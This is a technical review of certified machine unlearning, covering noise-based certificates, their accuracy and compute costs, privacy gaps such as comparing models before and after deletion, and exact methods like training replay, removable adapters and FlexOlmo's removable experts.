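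Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation in practice, and a provider can choose better settings than these round numbers. But a bigger network still needs a longer noise vector for the same guarantee. That much noise may leave little of the original model. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes certified methods as essentially "re-training in disguise" when their proofs ignore how the model was trained.

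### Clipping the model at every step

Koloskova and colleagues also propose a version called model clipping, which clips the weights instead of the gradients. After every training step, it shrinks the whole vector of weights to a length of at most C₂, then adds noise. The weights of two runs are therefore never more than 2C₂ apart just before noise is added, however far the gradients push them apart.

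To see why this works, suppose σ is about 1.5 times C₂. The possible results of the two runs then overlap by at least half at each step, which lets us pair their random draws so that both runs land on exactly the same weights at least half the time. After that, they can use the same noise and stay identical. The chance that their weights still differ after 17 steps is at most 0.5^17, or about 0.000008. This proves certified unlearning with an epsilon of zero and a delta below 0.00001.

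A provider who accepts a larger epsilon can use less noise. For an epsilon of 1, Sarmasarkar and colleagues took 40 noisy steps with a C₂ of 0.2 and a σ of 0.1.

### Accuracy and compute in small networks

Koloskova and colleagues tested their methods on two networks, one with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one with about 20,000 weights for CIFAR-10 photographs. The forget set was a random 10% of the data, and the target was an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001. They counted the epochs (passes through the data) each method needed to reach a given accuracy, including the epochs of ordinary fine-tuning at the end.

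On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning took 20% to 50% fewer epochs than retraining to reach accuracies between 30% and 50%. In one experiment, 30 noisy steps made the model worse, but with ordinary fine-tuning it then quickly overtook the model being retrained from scratch. A simpler method, which adds noise to the weights only once before fine-tuning, saved 16% in one comparison.

These savings are encouraging, but the accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10% and good classifiers exceed 90%. The noise levels listed for the gradient-clipping runs also seem to correspond to a Rényi order of 1, which would make the guarantee weaker than the stated target.

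Koloskova and colleagues reached a higher accuracy by starting from ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on public data. They froze it and trained only a small "head" on top, so the noise affected far fewer weights. At 85% accuracy, noisy fine-tuning saved 10% of the epochs. As with sharded training on top of a public network, the guarantee covers only the data used to train the head.

The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues supports the claim that the noise removes the forget set's influence. After model clipping on their CIFAR-100 network, the auditor's guesses about the unlearned batches gave a lower bound on epsilon of about zero, even when the target epsilon was 100,000. When they instead fine-tuned on the retain set without clipping or noise, the audit showed that epsilon was at least 81.5, so further training alone had left clear traces of the forget set.

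The auditor found no leak, even though an epsilon of 100,000 gives no useful guarantee. The amount of noise explains much of this. It was only 0.001 per weight, but across about 270,000 weights it formed a vector about 0.5 long, while the clipped model was at most 0.225 long. The noise therefore obscured most of what the model had learned, and the procedure's true epsilon was probably far below the proved limit. The audit was also too weak to test such a large epsilon. It used only six candidate batches, and even perfect guesses in ten runs would have shown only that epsilon was at least 4.

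### Adding noise one block at a time

The noise reduces accuracy much more in larger networks. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich applied standard noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with several million weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

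One proposal is to divide the weights into blocks. The provider takes a few noisy steps on one block while the others stay frozen, then moves on to the next until every block has received noise. The noise per weight is the same as when all the weights are updated together, but each step disturbs fewer of them, so with four blocks each noise vector is half as long.

Splitting the weights into k blocks can leave the total guarantee unchanged. Each block gets 1/k of the allowed Rényi divergence, which alone would require more noise. But each block also holds only part of the weights and of the gradient, so both clipping limits can shrink by a factor of about √k. The two effects cancel in the formula for σ². The provider must take k times as many noisy steps, but ordinary fine-tuning still accounts for most of the running time.

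The next table gives test accuracy after a network for handwritten digits had to forget every image of a 5. The retrained model cannot recognise a 5 either, which limits its score.

| Epsilon | Standard noisy fine-tuning | Block by block | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14.2% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| 90 | 34.8% | 88.5% | 89.3% |

ViT-Tiny also regained accuracy through fine-tuning when unlearning a random 10% of its training photographs. With an epsilon of 50, four blocks of noise lowered its accuracy to 41.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 89.9%. With an epsilon of 30, accuracy fell to 20.6% and then rose to 89.3%. The number of blocks and how the weights were divided made little difference to the final accuracy.

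However, all of these epsilons are too large to rule out much. At an epsilon of 30, the probability of an outcome can differ by a factor of about ten trillion. A detector with a false alarm rate of one in a billion could still catch practically every unlearned model without contradicting the certificate. Lowering epsilon from 50 to 1 with the other settings unchanged would take about 31 times as much noise per weight, according to Dolgova and Stich's formula.

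The problem is greater still for their ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where epsilon was 165,000. Forgetting one category took 0.8 minutes on average, compared with 44 minutes for retraining, and test accuracy was 83.8% instead of 85.3%. The procedure is therefore fast and loses little accuracy, but with an epsilon that large, any evidence of forgetting has to come from tests.

### A certificate that rests on an estimate

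Dolgova and Stich also reduce the noise by changing what the proof assumes about the starting models. Standard noisy fine-tuning has to work for any two models within the clipping limit, even unrelated ones. The original and retrained models may be much closer together if their training runs use the same initial weights and order of examples. A proof can pair the runs this way because each model on its own still has the correct distribution.

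They therefore replace the largest possible distance, 2C₀, with a value Δ that the distance between the paired models rarely exceeds. Nobody knows Δ for a deep network in advance, so they estimate it by training ten pairs of models and measuring how far apart the weights in each pair end up. The two models in a pair train on the same examples, except that 10% of one model's examples are replaced with others from the retain set. Their value was 0.25 for ViT-Tiny and 50 for ResNet-18.

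The certificate therefore guarantees the stated epsilon and delta only if the original and retrained models are within Δ of each other, which the proof does not establish. Ten pairs are also weak evidence about rare failures. Even if all ten distances were below Δ, a standard 95% confidence limit would allow up to 26% of pairs to exceed Δ. Showing that failures are as rare as the delta of 0.00001 would take about 300,000 pairs without a failure.

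If a later estimate of the distance is larger, the provider can recalculate epsilon without repeating the unlearning. For ViT-Tiny, doubling the distance would raise an epsilon of 50 to about 140. Dolgova and Stich recommend making a new estimate whenever the kind of deletion changes much. Their estimate for ViT-Tiny doubled when the forget set was a whole category instead of a random sample. An estimate from typical deletions may therefore be too low for a volunteer with a very unusual medical history.

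The estimate also takes compute, since ten pairs require about 20 full trainings, or roughly 15 hours for the ResNet-18. Unlearning saves about 43 minutes per request, so the provider would have to handle about 20 requests before the estimate and unlearning together took less time than retraining after each request.

For some models, a proven bound can replace the estimate. Dolgova and Stich point to existing bounds for convex losses and certain shallow networks. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows more generally that noise for unlearning only has to cover the changes that deletions could cause while the retain set stays fixed, whereas noise for differential privacy has to cover the worst case over all datasets.

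A limit based on the actual data can be much smaller than the worst-case limit. Suppose a survey publishes the median of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. In the worst case, half the answers are 0 and half are 1, and removing one person can move the median by 0.5. But if the 999 retained answers all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the removed answer can't have moved the median by more than 0.02. The same certificate then needs at most a twenty-fifth of the noise. To do the same with a neural network, a provider would need a proven limit on how far the forget set could have moved the weights, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

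## What does the guarantee leave uncovered?

A certificate limits what one released model can reveal about the forget set. The limit still holds after any later processing that uses no further information from the forget set. That information can come from easily overlooked sources, such as an old copy of the model or other people's decisions to withdraw their data. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform, and the guarantee does not cover information that a model retrained without the forget set would also contain.

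### When the forget set comes back

If a hospital fine-tunes the certified Delphi-2M on files that include the withdrawn volunteer's history, the certificate then compares two models that have both been trained on that history. The certificate remains true even if both models can reproduce it. Removing the history from the hospital's model would require a second round of unlearning.

Deleted data can also survive in the system built around a language model. Xu and colleagues list search indexes, caches and the long-term memories of AI agents. For example, a clinic's chatbot might look up patient notes and paste them into the prompt before it answers. It can then give the volunteer's diagnosis even if its model has no trace of the volunteer's history. Deleting the note may not be enough either, if an agent has already written a summary of it. Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of a model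 cannot establish that data has been removed from the system around it. If another company holds a copy, its statement that it has deleted the data does not establish removal either.

### Comparing the models before and after

Someone with an old copy of the model can also learn about the forget set by comparing that copy with the new model. In the survey example, the mean of 1,000 responses was 0.5002, and the mean of the remaining 999 was about 0.4998 after one person withdrew. Either mean alone reveals little about that person's response, but anyone with both unrounded means can multiply each by its number of responses to get totals of 500.2 and 499.3. The difference is 0.9, the response that the person wanted deleted. The new mean made it possible to recover this response, even though the survey had unlearned it exactly.

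Comparing a machine-learning model before and after unlearning can likewise reveal that a record was deleted. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether an observer could tell that a classifier had learned from a particular record and then been retrained without it. They scored the observer on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one model that generalized well, the observer scored close to 0.5 with only the original model's predictions, but 0.89 with predictions from both the original and retrained models.

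Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found that language models can leak whole passages in this way. They fine-tuned two models on benchmark data, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The table gives the share of forgotten passages for which they recovered the second half word for word, given the first half.

| Benchmark and model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
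|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

The retrained models revealed very little by themselves, as we would expect from the guarantee. Much of the leak comes from the original model, which someone could have attacked even without a deletion request. But releasing the retrained model increased the exposure of people in the forget set, in one case more than doubling the share of passages recovered.

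Researchers disagree about whether this counts against unlearning. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) leaves such comparisons out of its definition of deletion, arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. That may be a fair reading of a provider's legal duty, but it is less reassuring to a volunteer if hundreds of researchers have already downloaded the old weights.

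Differential privacy in the original training protects against the comparison. Suppose the provider trained the original model with an epsilon of 0.1 for each record, and later retrains from scratch with fresh random choices. The new model never used the volunteer's record, so an epsilon of 0.1 still limits what an observer with both models can learn about it. Chen and colleagues found that differential privacy worked in practice, as did publishing only the predicted label without its probability.

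People who stay in the dataset can lose privacy too. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that comparing predictions before and after unlearning can make retained records easier to identify. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) cites a more extreme theoretical result. A program can perform a certain task privately as long as nobody withdraws, but after a few deletions, each followed by perfect retraining, an observer can reconstruct almost all the remaining data. The outputs that the retraining standard requires can sometimes reveal data themselves.

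### What the provider keeps

Many certificates cover only what the provider publishes. In the simplest method by Neel's group, for example, the certificate does not cover the noise-free weights, which stay private. Chourasia and Shah prove that private information of this kind can expose deleted records. For any epsilon above zero, they construct a method that satisfies the certificate at every release but reveals the deleted record to anyone who sees enough later releases.

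Suppose, for example, that the provider secretly remembers whether the volunteer had heart disease. Each published model contains one irrelevant digit, 0 or 1. In a retrained model, this digit would be set by a fair coin toss, but the provider makes it match the secret answer 54% of the time. A single release meets an epsilon of 0.1, because 54/50 and 50/46 are both below e^0.1, or about 1.105. But after 1,000 releases, the more common digit matches the secret answer more than 99% of the time. The provider uses the secret again for each release, so the later releases are not post-processing of the first.

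Nobody would build such a system on purpose, but calculations saved to speed up future deletions could leak in a similar way. Chourasia and Shah would forbid hidden state, so that each deletion starts from the published model and the current data. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) extends the guarantee to everything the system stores after a deletion, which also limits what a thief could learn by breaking into the provider's computers. A provider can make this guarantee easier to meet by building the model from a small part of the data, since deleting a record outside that part takes little or no work.

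### Requests that depend on the model

People may ask for their data to be deleted because of what a model reveals about them. Gupta and colleagues give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, prompting those people to request deletion. Such requests, called adaptive, depend on the random choices made in training, so a proof that assumes requests are independent of those choices no longer applies.

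The sharded training of Bourtoule and colleagues can fail completely under adaptive deletion requests. Gupta and colleagues prove this with a very simple example, adapted here to 300 patients with two identical records each. The provider scatters the 600 records at random over three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives a patient's diagnosis if it holds one of their records and otherwise gives no answer. The system returns the majority output, so it gets a patient right only if their two records are in different shards, which is the case for about two thirds of the patients, or 200.

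Now suppose those 200 patients withdraw. Each of the remaining 100 has both records in the same shard, so the system gets none of them right. Full retraining would scatter the records across the shards again and get about 67 right. An observer could tell the two systems apart almost every time, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any useful epsilon. If the same number of patients had withdrawn for unrelated reasons, the unlearning would have been exact.

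Gupta and colleagues also attacked sharded neural networks trained on three image datasets. They guessed each image's shard from how confident each model was about it, then deleted the images they assigned to half of the shards. If the networks had been fully retrained, the models in the targeted shards would have done worse than the others half the time. The actual frequency differed from half by more than chance would explain.

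Their repair uses differential privacy to hide the random choices instead of the training records. The provider adds noise when it combines the shards' predictions, so the answers reveal little about which shard holds which record. Each answer uses up some of a fixed privacy allowance, and the provider must retrain everything when the allowance runs out. With a total epsilon of 0.5, an epsilon of 0.001 per answer and a delta of 0.00001, the provider can give about 2,700 answers under their formula.

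The proved guarantee is too weak to be very useful. Let ε be the total allowance and k the number of shards. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the certificate has an epsilon of ε²k and a delta of e^(−ε²k/2). If ε²k is 1, delta is about 0.6. Raising ε²k to 10 lowers delta to 0.007 but makes epsilon 10. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems give no useful values in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise than the theorems require stopped the attack and reduced accuracy modestly, though a different attack might still have worked.

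Methods that draw all their noise after a request arrives avoid the problem, because the request cannot depend on noise that has not been drawn yet. Noisy fine-tuning is one of these methods, since its proof holds for any starting weights and any retain set.

The assumption of independent requests is still common. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) makes it for a new method that handles a stream of deletions. The meaning of "nonadaptive" also varies. Gupta and colleagues use it for requests that don't depend on any published model, but *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also includes requests chosen after seeing the initial model, as long as the whole list is fixed before the first deletion. The 200 patients' requests in the example would count as nonadaptive under that broader definition, yet they break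 the guarantee of sharded training.

### Retained data shaped by the forget set

Retraining from scratch with fresh random choices can still reveal a deleted record if the retained data depend on it. Chourasia and Shah give an example in which a database contains either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2, and the "model" is their sum, which is −1 or 1. Everyone knows that contributors will withdraw the negative numbers if the sum is negative and the positive numbers otherwise. This leaves only 2 in the first database and only −2 in the second, so someone who sees only the new sum can tell whether the deleted numbers included −1 or 1.

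Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one doesn't help here, because the retrained model learns from the same remaining records. Chourasia and Shah therefore compare it with a model made without the deleted record or any request that record influenced. They prove that a method can meet this standard under adaptive requests only if it also protects the privacy of the remaining records, which noisy fine-tuning does not do.

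Differential privacy for the remaining records is enough to extend the guarantee to requests that depend on earlier models. Suppose a method's Rényi divergence is at most a when requests are independent of the models, and its differential privacy for the remaining records has a divergence of at most b. If each request can depend on p earlier models, the total divergence is at most a + pb. With a at 0.1, b at 0.2 and three earlier models, the bound is 0.7.

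Synthetic data create a similar dependence without any adaptive requests. A provider might add the 400,000 artificial histories from Delphi-2M to the training data for its next model. If the volunteer then withdraws, the provider deletes the real history and retrains. This is exact unlearning for the listed forget set, but the retrained model still learns from the volunteer through the artificial histories.

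Some developers train language models on text from other models. *FictionalQA* (2025) mentions one model reportedly trained on outputs from Llama 2, and another group that extracted instruction data from Llama 3 models to train their own. Some unlearning methods also use synthetic text. *GUARD* (2025) tests synthetic examples as a substitute for the retain set when estimating how training examples affect one another. GPT-4 flagged fewer than 3% of the synthetic examples as containing people or things from the forget set. This kind of check can find a copied name, but it would miss a slight change in how often one disease follows another.

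The closure proof suggests two remedies. If the provider trained the original model with differential privacy, the artificial histories are post-processing of a private model, so that model's epsilon bounds what they reveal about the volunteer. Otherwise, the provider can generate new histories from a certified model and discard the old ones.

### Rounding inside the procedure

Rounding a certified model after release is harmless, but rounding during unlearning can break the certificate. In the earlier survey example, the software keeps the old mean of 0.5002 and adds Gaussian noise, while the correct mean would be 0.4998. If the software rounds the noise to two decimal places before adding it, every result based on the old mean ends in 02 if positive and 98 if negative. With the correct mean, these endings are swapped. The last two digits and the sign therefore reveal which mean the survey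 used, however large the noise is. Adding exact noise and rounding only the sum would have preserved the guarantee.

Real software keeps many more digits, but the same kind of risk remains. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which finite precision broke proofs about differential privacy and classifier robustness. They developed a check that a provider runs on the actual weights before releasing them.

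The main case is ridge regression, used here to fit a simple layer of weights on top of a frozen network. The weights θ solve Hθ = B, where H and B are built from sums over the retained records. Each deletion subtracts one record's terms and rounds the result, so the stored H and B slowly drift from their true values. For example, if the true equation is 3θ = 1.5, retraining gives θ = 0.5. If the stored equation has drifted to 3θ = 1.53, a weight of 0.51 solves it exactly but is still 2% away from the retrained value.

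Zhao and colleagues instead bound the distance to the solution of the true equation. Let P be an approximate inverse of H, and θ the weights that the software produced. The distance is at most

ρ/(1 − δ),

where ρ is an upper limit on the size of P(B − Hθ), and δ (not the delta of a certificate) is an upper limit on how far PH is from the identity, which must be below 1. In the example, take P = 0.33. Then P(B − Hθ) is 0.33 × (1.5 − 1.53), so ρ is 0.0099, and PH is 0.99, so δ is 0.01. The bound is 0.0099/0.99 = 0.01, which is exactly the true error. The software does not know the true H and B, so it tracks how far rounding could have moved them and enlarges ρ and δ to match.

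An experiment compared this check with one that tests only the stored equation, using a deliberately difficult series of deletions. An output was acceptable if it was within 0.1% of the retrained weights.

| Precision of the stored sums | Check | Acceptable outputs approved | Unacceptable outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | Stored equation | 7,293 of 7,293 | 1,703 of 1,703 |
| 32 bits | Zhao and colleagues | 4,838 of 7,293 | 0 of 1,703 |
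| 64 bits | Zhao and colleagues | 9,000 of 9,000 | none occurred |

Four of the 9,000 outputs at 32 bits were too close to the limit to classify. The new check stopped all 1,703 false releases, but it also held back a third of the good outputs. A slower version that does more computation at release approved 99.97% of the good outputs. Storing the sums at 64 bits eliminated the problem in this test.

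Zhao and colleagues also applied their checks to four published methods. For the Newton-step method of Guo's group, accounting strictly for rounding made full retraining necessary two requests earlier in one run, four earlier in another and no earlier in a third. All 15 certificates checked for ScaleGUN, a method for data arranged as networks, remained valid. CEU, a method for deleting links from such networks, produced weights that typically differed from the retrained ones by 8.9%. That is far above the 0.1% limit Zhao and colleagues set, though it does not contradict CEU's own guarantee, which is about probabilities.

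A bound on the distance between weights can stop holding when the weights are processed further. In one test, no weights stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, could meet the 0.1% limit, so converting an approved model to that format would break the guarantee. To get a guarantee that survives later changes, the provider has to add noise in proportion to the bound. Zhao and colleagues show that Laplace noise with a scale of C/ε, where C is the bound, gives a guarantee with an epsilon of ε and a delta of zero, if the reference gets the same noise. The computer has to generate the noise carefully enough that its last digits do not reveal the original value.

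The check catches a provider's own numerical errors, but it would not satisfy an outsider who suspects the training log was forged. It is also limited to small models so far. The largest trainable part had 3,073 weights, on top of a frozen language model with 3 billion, and Zhao and colleagues note that their faster version does not scale to large trainable blocks.

### Facts that retraining would keep

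Even perfectly certified unlearning does not remove information that a model can also learn from the retained data. If a language model unlearns one newspaper's report of a court ruling, but reports from forty other newspapers remain in the training data, the model should still be able to describe the ruling. A model may also be able to infer a removed fact from retained ones. If the retained text includes the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in the capital of France, the model may be able to infer that Paris is the capital, even if every sentence stating this directly was in the forget set.

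Yoon and colleagues accept both consequences because the model is answering from data it is allowed to use. They also accept that a retrained model may invent a plausible answer when it lacks the evidence for a correct one. A company that wants its chatbot not to discuss the ruling therefore needs a filter or a trained refusal, even if it has unlearned the report. If it wants the model never to learn about a subject, it has to filter that subject out of the data before training.

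A model can also stop reciting the forget set but keep a skill it learned from that data, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. Their example is a model trained on unauthorized solutions to mathematics problems. Suppose the original model solves 70% of new problems and a model retrained without the solutions would solve 55%. If the unlearned model refuses every problem in the forget set but still solves 69% of new ones, it has kept 14 of the 15 percentage points it gained from the solutions. If the retrained model would also solve 69%, there is nothing left to remove, so the unlearned model's score on new problems means little unless it is compared with the retrained model's.

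Yoon and colleagues therefore accept that correct unlearning can make a model worse at something its users value. A method that preserves the skill may be useful, but by their definition it has not unlearned the data. Poisoned data are an easier case, since nobody wants to keep the behaviour that the attacker planted. But in experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, existing methods often failed to remove the effects of a forget set made up entirely of poisoned examples.

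A developer who cannot afford to retrain might estimate the comparison instead. Gunn describes a way to predict what a measurement of a model would have been if chosen data had been left out of training. For example, it could estimate how likely a model would have been to produce a particular piece of content without training on one artist's work. It could in principle also estimate the 55% in the mathematics example. Its accuracy depends on an assumption about how smoothly the measurement responds to changes in the data, which Gunn has tested only in small experiments with a tiny language model.

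### What "unlearning" should mean

Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to making a model indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained without the data in a precisely listed forget set. They would give other goals other names, such as "suppression" for lowering the probability of certain answers, "editing" for replacing a fact, and "refusal" for training the model to decline. They mainly criticize papers whose tests don't match their promise to remove data, such as those that use TOFU without a retrained model.

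The case for a broader meaning of "unlearning" is that many people who want a model to forget something cannot list the data that taught it. A government worried about weapons does not care which documents taught the model to help build them. Xu and colleagues point out that facts and abilities may come from unknown records, and that a forget set assembled for convenience can miss some of the sources. If the list is incomplete, retraining without those records could leave the dangerous ability almost untouched and still count as perfect unlearning under the narrow definition. Developers already use the word in the broader sense, and many products only need to stop users from getting the content out.

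Yoon and colleagues agree that these goals matter but note that someone has to decide how much each one covers. Forgetting how to make a bomb could mean losing step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Forgetting Stephen King could cover the author's life, the novels, or every discussion of the films based on them. No one can settle these questions from the training data. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each has its own standard of evidence.

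That compromise seems sensible, because a guarantee can last for only one of the two goals. With a listed forget set, the closure proof can exclude later steps that reuse the set and cover all other steps. A goal such as "this model cannot help make a bomb" has no forget set to exclude, so post-processing could include training the model on a bomb-making manual. No method can guarantee that the ability will stay removed after such training, but a developer can still measure how much data and computation it takes to restore it.

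## Can a provable guarantee be cheaper than retraining a large language model?

A provable guarantee can be cheaper than retraining if the proof uses information about how the developer trained the model. Without that information, a provable method can hardly do better than retraining from scratch. Developers who plan for deletion before training have several cheaper options, one of which has worked on a language model with 37 billion weights. Each has a drawback, such as extra storage, a worse model, or a guarantee that covers only part of the training data.

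### Retraining in disguise

Some certificates hold for any training algorithm. Noisy fine-tuning, for example, adds enough noise to hide any starting weights within its clipping limit, so the provider does not need to know how those weights were produced. Gunn proves that a method with this kind of certificate makes no material use of the trained model.

The proof relies on a deliberately awkward training algorithm, B. Choose an example x that is not in the dataset. If B's training data include x, B returns a blank model with every weight at zero. Otherwise it trains normally. Now compare two providers:

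- The first runs B on the dataset, gets a properly trained model, and uses the method to remove the forget set.
- The second runs B on the dataset plus x, gets a blank model, and uses the method to remove the forget set and x.

Both providers have the same retain set. The certificate holds for every training algorithm, including B, so both results must be close to the same reference and therefore to each other. The second provider started with a blank model, so anything useful in its result came from the data. The method works about as well from a blank model as from a trained one, so it amounts to retraining.

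"Close" is slightly looser here than in the certificate because the argument applies the inequalities twice, which doubles epsilon and multiplies delta by 1 + e^ε. If epsilon is 0.1 and the method produces a bad model 5% of the time from the trained weights, it will produce a bad model from a blank one at most 5% × e^0.2, or about 6.1%, of the time, plus a tiny amount for delta.

Dolgova and Stich make a similar argument by starting noisy fine-tuning from random weights. Suppose that retraining takes 100,000 steps to reach good accuracy, but noisy fine-tuning of the original model takes only 1,000. The certificate covers any two starting models, so 1,000 steps from random weights should do nearly as well. But that would be a way to retrain in 1,000 steps, which contradicts the assumption that retraining takes 100,000.

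This argument weakens as epsilon grows. The probability of failure from random weights is at most e^ε times the probability from the original model, plus 2δ. If the original model leads to failure 5% of the time, the limit is 5.5% for an epsilon of 0.1 and 13.6% for an epsilon of 1. For an epsilon of 3 it is above 100%, so there is no contradiction. A method with a large epsilon can therefore avoid the contradiction, but its certificate rules out very little.

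Noisy fine-tuning took up to 50% fewer epochs than retraining in Koloskova and colleagues' small networks, which is compatible with both arguments. At an epsilon of 1, the procedure may do somewhat worse when it starts from random weights. If it does equally well from there, it is simply a faster way to train.

### When the arguments do not apply

Dolgova and Stich assume that the amount of compute the method uses does not depend on its starting weights, and that retraining takes about as long when the target probability of success is slightly lower. They present the result as a tension between usefulness and speed, not a strict impossibility.

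The first condition also matters for Gunn's conclusion, because the proposition compares the method's results, not its running times. For example, when a loss has a single lowest point, gradient descent reaches nearly the same result from any starting point, but it finishes sooner from good weights. A certificate can then hold for every training algorithm. A language model's loss does not have a single lowest point.

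Both arguments also apply only to methods that reliably produce a good model. A program that replaces every model with random weights satisfies the certificate perfectly, with an epsilon of zero, and takes almost no computation. Gunn therefore warns against relying on certified unlearning without analysing whether the resulting model works.

The more practical option is a proof that covers only certain training algorithms. The proof for sharded training applies only to models trained on separate shards, which excludes B. Differentially private training also excludes B, because it limits the effect of each record and a single record can make B erase every weight. Dolgova and Stich's reduced-noise certificate assumes that the original and retrained models end up close together. Heinzler and colleagues' approach likewise uses a limit on how far deletions could have moved the model when the retain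 set stays fixed.

### The cost to beat

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 7 × 10^23 operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, 1,000 chips need about three weeks, or 500,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, one retraining costs about $1 million. Retraining a model with ten times the weights on the same text would cost about $10 million.

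One retraining can handle every unlearning request that has arrived since the previous retraining. A provider that can wait six months between retrainings therefore has less need for a cheaper method than one that must respond within days.

It is possible to provably unlearn text from a language model by repeating only the part of training that the deleted text could have affected, even when training changes all the weights. Yang and Yeung's claim that exact and certified guarantees do not transfer to such models fairly describes methods that need a convex loss, such as the Newton step, but not this approach.

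### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that logs enough information during training to reproduce the run exactly. It records 32 bytes for each microbatch, the small group of examples that the GPU processes at once, and keeps an ordered list of the examples. When a deletion request arrives, the provider loads weights saved before the first use of the deleted text, and the system repeats the rest of training without that text.

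The system reproduced both the weights and the optimizer's stored values to the last bit. The tests used Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion, all on a single GPU with fixed software. Exact replay would be harder for large developers, who train on thousands of chips at once, because results can differ in their last digits depending on the order in which the chips' calculations are added.

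Whether deletion is exact also depends on which training procedure it is compared with. Replay leaves gaps where the deleted text was, while a developer training from scratch would normally pack the remaining text into full batches. *Unlearning at Scale* treats these as two different training procedures and claims exact deletion only relative to the one that leaves gaps.

How much retraining a provider can avoid depends on when the model first used the deleted text. If training passes through the data once in random order, and the provider has saved the weights from every step, k random deletions require repeating an average of k/(k + 1) of the run. That is 50% for one deletion, 90% for nine and 99% for 99. *Unlearning at Scale* also concludes that large, scattered requests force nearly full replay. Training on the same data several times increases the share that must be repeated. Delphi-2M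 used each history about 64 times, so even one deletion would require repeating about 99% of its training.

A developer can make a short replay more likely by putting the data most likely to attract deletion requests near the end of training. If a hospital's records appear only in the last 5% of training, removing them never requires replaying more than that 5%. The log takes up 32 megabytes for a million microbatches, but the saved copies of the model take up much more space. With the usual optimizer, Adam, which keeps two further numbers for every weight, each copy of a 2.8-billion-weight model occupies about 34 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number.

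### Removable adapters

Adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, make sharded training more practical for language models. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a method that divides the fine-tuning data into slices and trains the adapters in a different layer on each slice. It trains these sets of adapters in order, keeping the earlier sets in place.

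If a deleted record was in slice 3, the provider switches off the adapters for slice 3 and every later slice. The remaining model never used that record, so the provider can keep serving users without retraining immediately. Because all the adapters are in one saved model, this method reduces the storage needed for sharded and sliced training by a factor equal to the number of slices.

The drawback is that deletions discard some of what the model has learned. With ten slices, an average of only 4.5 stay active after one random deletion. The paper therefore also considers training several versions with the slices in different orders. Suppose the provider trains a second version in reverse order. After a deletion from slice 3, the first version keeps two slices and the second keeps seven. If the provider always uses the better version, an average of seven slices stay active after one random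 deletion.

### Removable experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. A small component called a router chooses which experts process each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to let an organization contribute to a language model and later withdraw its data.

Each organization receives a copy of a model trained on public text. It freezes that model, adds one new expert to each layer, and trains only the new experts and their row of the router on its own data. The contributed experts never train together. The developer then combines them in one model and stacks the router rows. To withdraw an organization's data, the developer deletes its experts and its row.

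Suppose the router sends each token to the two experts with the highest scores, and for one token it scores a hospital's expert 3.0, the public expert 2.0 and a newspaper's expert 1.5. If the hospital withdraws, the public and newspaper experts process the token. Neither ever trained with the hospital's expert, so the remaining model is the same as if the hospital had never taken part. Removing the hospital's expert is therefore exact unlearning of its whole dataset, and it takes no further training.

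Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. They used public web text and seven other datasets, including news, computer code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, adding the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The combined model also did better than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so the ability to remove data did not reduce quality in this comparison.

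The guarantee has limits for individual requests. If one patient withdraws from the hospital's dataset, the hospital has to retrain its expert or remove it entirely. Shi and colleagues also allow for training the expert with differential privacy, so that a single withdrawal needs no change. The public model cannot be removed. A newspaper article's influence also survives removal if someone copied the article into a Reddit post, because the Reddit expert would have learned from it separately.

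An optional last step would weaken the guarantee. Shi and colleagues suggest improving the router after merging by training all its rows together on public text that resembles each private dataset. The hospital's expert would then influence the newspaper's row, so the developer would have to repeat this training after the hospital withdrew.

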